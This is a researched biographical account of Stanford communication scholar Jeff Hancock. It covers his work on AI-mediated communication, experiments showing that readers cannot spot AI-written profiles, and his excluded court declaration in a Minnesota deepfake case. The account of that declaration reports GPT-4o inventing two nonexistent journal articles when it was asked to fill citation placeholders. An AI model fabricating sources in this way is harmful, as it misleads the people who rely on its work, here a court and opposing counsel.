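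The design isolated the effect of belief, as intended, but it did not test whether the chatbots of 2018 could have kept up such a conversation, and it covered only a single chat. Ho (2018), in the dissertation Hancock supervised, found that a partner's identity did affect how people disclosed and their later well-being, so the equivalence was less complete than the published experiment suggests.

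In AI research, Hancock became best known for an idea about software that helps one person write to another, unlike a chatbot, which is itself a party to the conversation. According to Naaman, a Cornell Tech professor, the idea started around 2017, when Xiao Ma was studying how Airbnb hosts describe themselves and how trustworthy they seem. If software could learn what makes a host sound trustworthy, it could write the host's description.

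In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), Hancock, Naaman and Levy defined the idea and set out what researchers should study. The definition requires people at both ends and an AI that works on the message for one of them. Talking to Siri doesn't count, because there is no person at the other end. Programs that choose which posts or emails people see don't count either. By this definition, the Facebook experiment was not about AI-mediated communication, since Kramer's program hid posts but did not rewrite them.

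Hancock and his two co-authors compared these systems by how much they change a message, the medium they work in, the goal they pursue, how much supervision they have, and whether they serve the sender or the receiver. The systems range from spelling correctors, which make small changes the writer can see, to programs that carry on nearly all of an online dating conversation for the user, which the three foresaw in 2020.

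Hancock and colleagues' main concern was that older theories assume people write their own messages. In Walther's hyperpersonal model, for example, senders choose carefully what to show of themselves. It was unclear how receivers would interpret those choices once a machine was making them. They described an early study in which pairs worked on a task by text. When the conversation went badly, participants blamed their partner less if AI had suggested replies.

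Language might also change. Other researchers had found that Gmail's suggested replies were too cheerful, and people tend to pick up each other's wording. Hancock told Stanford HAI that such a small bias could matter at Google's scale, but admitted that people might have written the same thing anyway. He also worried about tools that make writing more authoritative. If they learned from existing ideas of authority, he said, "everyone will be made to sound like older white males."

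In an experiment published in 2019, Hancock, French, Ma, Naaman and Maurice Jakesch, then a doctoral student at Cornell, asked readers to rate how much they trusted Airbnb hosts based on their profiles. Readers trusted hosts equally whether they were told that people had written all the profiles or that AI had helped with all of them. When they were told that the set was mixed, they lost trust in any profile that looked to them like the work of AI. The team named this the Replicant Effect. It suggests that suspicion of AI use damages trust more than AI use itself, and that an honest writer can lose readers' trust by sounding formulaic.

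### Can people recognize AI-written profiles?

That result made it important to know whether readers' suspicions were accurate. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) tested this in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, using six experiments with 4,600 participants. The paper appeared in 2023 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had also published the Facebook study. Jakesch and Naaman designed the experiments, Jakesch ran them, and Hancock contributed to the final text.

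The researchers collected real self-descriptions from online job, dating and Airbnb host profiles and trained language models to write similar ones. Participants read a selection and judged which ones AI had written. In the three main experiments they were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Participants in the dating experiment who could earn money for correct answers reached 51.6 percent, and those in the job experiment who learned after each answer whether they were right reached 51.2 percent.

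Participants nevertheless agreed with each other slightly more often than chance would produce, so they must have shared some of the same wrong ideas. The researchers looked for these by comparing features of the texts with both the participants' judgments and the true source:

| Feature of the text | What participants tended to infer | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical or repetitive content | AI | More common in AI text |
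| Grammatical problems | AI | More common in human text |
| Long words or rare word pairs | AI | More common in human text |
| "I" and talk of family | Human | No significant difference |

Hancock had drawn much the same lesson about lie detection from his customs work.

Participants' wrong ideas explain only part of their failure. A separate group of 1,300 people marked texts as nonsensical or repetitive without being asked about AI. A simple rule based on their marks did better than the participants, but still identified the source only 58.8 percent of the time. The task was difficult mostly because the texts were very similar.

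In the last three experiments, Jakesch and colleagues used the shared ideas to fool people. They trained programs to predict which profiles readers would take for human, then used the programs to select AI-written profiles, which they called "more human than human." Readers judged 65.7 percent of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7 percent of the profiles written by people. For selected job profiles, the figure reached 71 percent.

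They doubted that training readers would help much, because new models could make any learned cue useless. They suggested instead that developers give AI an "accent," a way of writing that people would recognize without a label. This could work for a company's customer service, which has no reason to hide its use of AI, but it would do little against scammers, who would choose tools without the accent.

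The figures are for models of the GPT-3 generation, which still wrote noticeable nonsense. Participants in the labeling task marked 13.6 percent of the AI profiles as nonsensical, compared with 9.6 percent of the human ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, so even the cues that worked at the time are a poor guide now.

The lab's more recent work has moved from profiles to the workplace. In September 2025 Hancock, Angela Lee and researchers at the coaching company BetterUp published a survey of 1,150 American employees in *Harvard Business Review*. Forty percent said that in the past month they had received "workslop," the researchers' word for AI-generated work that looks finished but that the recipient has to fix or decipher. About half of those surveyed thought less of the colleague who had sent it. In the earlier text conversations, people had shifted some of the blame from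 their partner to the AI, but here they seem to have still blamed the sender. However, the survey recorded only what recipients believed, and the profile experiments give good reason to doubt that they could always tell when AI had done the work.

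## Policy leadership and the excluded court declaration, 2021 to 2026

In the early 2020s Hancock took on several policy posts alongside his research. He became faculty director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, founded in 2019 to study the abuse of social media platforms, and founding editor of its peer-reviewed *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*. The Observatory's researchers investigated child exploitation on networks such as Instagram and the spread of false claims about elections and vaccines, according to *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024), an NPR report republished by Michigan Public.

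Hancock and Renée DiResta, the Observatory's research manager, also represented Stanford in a project led by the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public and funded by a $3 million National Science Foundation grant. The researchers wanted to find ways to limit online disinformation through fast, collaborative research, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *The National Science Foundation Awards 3M to Collaborative UW and Stanford Team*.

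In February 2023 Hancock became co-director of the Cyber Policy Center, which included the Observatory and his own lab. He replaced the computer scientist Dan Boneh, who moved to a new program on governing the future web, and served alongside Nathaniel Persily, a law professor. The Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies and Stanford Law School ran the center jointly, and the institute made Hancock a senior fellow at the same time. He told the center that he hoped to bring in faculty from across the campus. He already counted ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier, among the center's subjects.

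### The Internet Observatory in 2024

By then the Observatory was in political trouble, mainly over the Election Integrity Partnership. The partnership, another joint project with the University of Washington, tracked false and misleading claims about the 2020 and 2022 elections. Republicans alleged that the researchers had colluded with government agencies and technology companies to suppress conservative speech, which the researchers denied. Representative Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed documents, and conservative groups sued three times. Stanford spent millions of dollars defending its staff and students.

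Alex Stamos, the founding director, left that post in November 2023. In June 2024, the technology newsletter Platformer reported in *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* that the university had not renewed DiResta's contract and that other members of the eight-person team had to look for jobs elsewhere. It also reported that the group would do no more research on elections and that Hancock would take over what remained, including the work on child safety. The journal, which had its own grant from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, would continue, as would an annual research conference.

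Stanford strongly disputed the word "dismantled." In a statement on the Stanford Internet Observatory website, it said the group was continuing under Hancock, in line with his research agenda, and that outside pressure had not shut it down. It said Stamos had stepped back for personal reasons and that staff would still study psychological and media questions about misinformation around the 2024 election. The statement acknowledged that the Observatory's founding grants would soon run out.

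Jordan celebrated the news as a victory for free speech. Jackson (2024), writing from the opposing side, argued in *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* that Stanford would be mainly to blame if the Observatory closed. Researchers and funders told Jackson that philanthropic support had held up better than expected and that nervous universities were less dependable. DiResta was on the board of Tech Policy Press, which published the article, but she had no part in writing it.

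Stanford and its critics disagreed mostly about why the Observatory changed, and less about the facts than their statements suggest. The Observatory's name and several of its programs survived, as Stanford said, but it lost its leaders and stopped tracking election rumors. Stanford attributed the changes to a shortage of money, but political pressure had probably contributed to that shortage. The Washington Post, cited in the NPR report, found that the Observatory had struggled to raise funds in an increasingly hostile climate.

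### An expert witness for Minnesota

Later in 2024 Hancock became involved in another dispute over misinformation and free speech, this time as a paid expert witness. Minnesota had passed a law in May 2023 on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of real people. The law, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), makes it a crime to spread a deepfake within 90 days before an election without the consent of the person shown. The offender must know, or have good reason to know, that it is a deepfake, and must intend to injure a candidate or influence the result. The state later added a penalty that disqualifies convicted candidates from office.

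In September 2024, Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson sued to overturn the law as a violation of the First Amendment. Kohls, a YouTube satirist known as Mr Reagan, had made a parody campaign video with an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. Franson, a Republican state representative, had shared it. In October they asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped Minnesota from enforcing the law while the case continued.

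Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, hired Hancock at $600 an hour to help oppose the injunction. Hancock had served as an expert witness in at least a dozen other cases, according to Minnesota Reformer's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI* (2024). On November 1, he submitted an expert declaration, a written statement of specialist opinion given under penalty of perjury. It was 12 pages long and had 15 citations, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert accused of using AI to fabricate court statement* (2024). Hancock argued that deepfakes make misinformation more persuasive and are hard to counter with ordinary fact-checking.

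That argument mattered because courts are reluctant to let a state punish political speech if others can answer it instead. Ellison used the declaration to argue that answering deepfakes, or "counterspeech," was not enough. He also submitted a declaration on the same subject from Jevin West, director of the Washington center that had led the National Science Foundation project.

### The missing articles

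On November 16 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the court to exclude Hancock's declaration. They had tried to look up one of his sources, "The Influence of Deepfake Videos on Political Attitudes and Behavior," supposedly published in the *Journal of Information Technology & Politics* in 2023, but the link did not work. They wrote in their motion that this was not just a copying error and that the "article doesn't exist," according to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* (2025).

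Besides citing this study, Hancock had described its finding that people may still struggle to tell real from manipulated content even when they know that deepfakes exist. Within days the law professor Eugene Volokh reported that a second article, "Deepfakes and the Illusion of Authenticity," also seemed to be imaginary. The Stanford Daily's reporters searched the journals' archives and could not find either article.

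Hancock answered in a second declaration on November 27. He admitted that two of the articles did not exist and that he had given the wrong authors for a third. He had used GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, to search the literature and help draft the text, and had not checked the citations it produced.

Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* reproduces his account of how the two invented articles got into the declaration. He outlined his points in Microsoft Word, then pasted some of them into GPT-4o and asked for a short paragraph. In two places his notes included the word "[cite]," a reminder to add a reference later. He believed GPT-4o had taken this as an instruction and supplied a reference. He pasted the results back into Word and edited the text, but with the reminders gone, he forgot to add the real sources.

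He apologized and said he had not meant to mislead anyone, but he did not withdraw his opinions. In a passage quoted in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT 'hallucinations' in court statement* (2024), he wrote that he stood "firmly behind all of the substantive points." He said he had known the right sources all along, including an article he had written with Jeremy Bailenson in 2021.

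Hancock's account plausibly explains how the false citations got into the text. It explains less well why he missed them, since he said he had edited the declaration extensively, and one of the invented articles appeared where he should have cited his own. The account also relied on his memory, and he said he could not recall exactly what he had typed. Techdirt's writer, who knew and liked Hancock, found the story credible but the conduct unacceptable in a court filing.

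### The request to correct the declaration

On the day Hancock explained himself, Ellison's office asked to file a corrected declaration, almost four weeks after the deadline. It said it had relied on Hancock for the research and had not known about the false citations until the other side pointed them out. It argued that the correction would not change the substance of the declaration.

The plaintiffs' lawyers objected in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison's Motion* (2024). They had an interest in discrediting the witness, but some of their points are easy to check. ChatGPT keeps a record of past conversations, so Hancock did not have to rely on his memory of the prompts. The lawyers asked Ellison's office to have him preserve the record, and the office passed the request to Hancock's own lawyer. They also quoted his February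 2023 warning that chatbots can "produce falsehoods or make stuff up."

The lawyers' most serious objection concerned the replacement for one of the invented articles. In his first declaration, Hancock said that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text because video engages several senses at once. He now cited his 2021 article with Bailenson in support. The lawyers pointed out that, according to the same article, people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video. Hancock and Bailenson had written only that deepfakes had the potential to deceive more. Hancock described the article as showing that people "may" trust misleading video more. This is weaker than what he had told the court, so the new citation did not fully support his claim.

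The lawyers also used Hancock's 2020 paper on AI-mediated communication against him, noting that it had favored telling readers when AI was involved. The declaration fits the paper's definition of AI-mediated communication, since GPT-4o wrote part of a message from one person to another. Hancock had not disclosed GPT-4o's involvement in his first declaration.

Ellison's office said it would not oppose excluding the original declaration if the judge refused the corrected one, the plaintiffs' lawyers reported in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Exclude* (2024).

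### Judge Provinzino's order

On January 10, 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota admitted West's declaration and excluded Hancock's in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*. She denied as moot the request to correct Hancock's declaration because she was not going to consider his testimony.

The plaintiffs had wanted the judge to apply the full Daubert test, the federal test of whether an expert's methods are reliable, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case. She declined because the rules for evidence are looser when a court is considering a preliminary injunction. Instead, she considered the competence, personal knowledge and credibility behind each declaration.

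The judge noted the irony that Hancock, an expert on AI and misinformation, had relied too heavily on AI in a case about its dangers. She called his explanation helpful, thorough and plausible, but held that citing invented sources "shatters his credibility with this Court." She was particularly troubled by his statement that he normally checks citations with reference software when he writes academic articles. He had not done so here, although she would have expected him to take more care with a document signed under penalty of perjury.

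Provinzino believed the false citations were unintentional and praised Hancock and Ellison for admitting them promptly. She did not fault Hancock for using AI in his research or dispute that he was qualified to give an opinion on deepfakes. She also did not decide whether his opinions were right. She reasoned that even if they were, a court could not accept false statements in a sworn declaration, whether or not the mistake was innocent.

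The judge excluded Hancock's testimony only from her decision on the injunction, so the order did not bar him from giving evidence later in the case. She also suggested that lawyers may now need to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the results.

Provinzino refused the injunction in a separate order that day, so the state won the main dispute without Hancock's help. Her reasons did not depend on how persuasive deepfakes are. She found that the law did not cover Kohls's videos, which he had labeled as parody, and that Franson had waited more than 16 months to ask for an injunction against a law she had voted for.

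A federal appeals court upheld that decision on February 9, 2026, leaving Minnesota free to enforce the law during the lawsuit, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported. The court later declined to rehear the appeal. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents the plaintiffs, says on its case page, *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), that the case then went on hold for possible coordination with a similar challenge by X Corp. The courts had not yet decided whether the law was constitutional.

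### Stanford's response and the new center

Stanford repeatedly declined to say whether Hancock would face discipline. GovTech's *Judge Blasts Stanford AI Expert's Credibility Over Fake, AI-Created Sources*, a republished newspaper report from January 2025, noted that Stanford students can be suspended for having a chatbot do most of an assignment without permission. Hancock did not answer the reporter's questions. He had continued teaching after the errors came to light. In early December 2024, he taught his introductory communication class over Zoom about the importance of citing a diverse range of scholars, a topic one student called "ironic" in an interview with The Stanford Daily.

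Hancock's next widely reported work was a September 2025 survey on "workslop," AI-made work that recipients have to fix. His Minnesota declaration had similarly left the opposing lawyers to do the checking he had skipped.

Hancock sits on the Science Board of BetterUp, his partner in the survey, according to BetterUp's *Jeff Hancock, PhD*. BetterUp sells coaching, so it has a commercial interest in showing that people need help working with AI. A similar result from researchers without ties to the company would be more persuasive.

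Also in September 2025, the Cyber Policy Center closed after six years. Its work continued "with a broader scope" at the new Tech Impact and Policy Center, according to a notice on the old center's website. Hancock, who had led the old center with Persily, became the founding director of the new one, according to Stanford University. The new center is based at the Freeman Spogli Institute.

The Tech Impact and Policy Center describes its mission as turning research into practical results that advance "human agency and well-being in the era of social media and AI." This mission is closer to the subjects Hancock had studied at his lab since 2015 than the old center's emphasis on democracy, security and geopolitics. The center scheduled a series of public lunchtime talks between February and May 2026, all streamed online.
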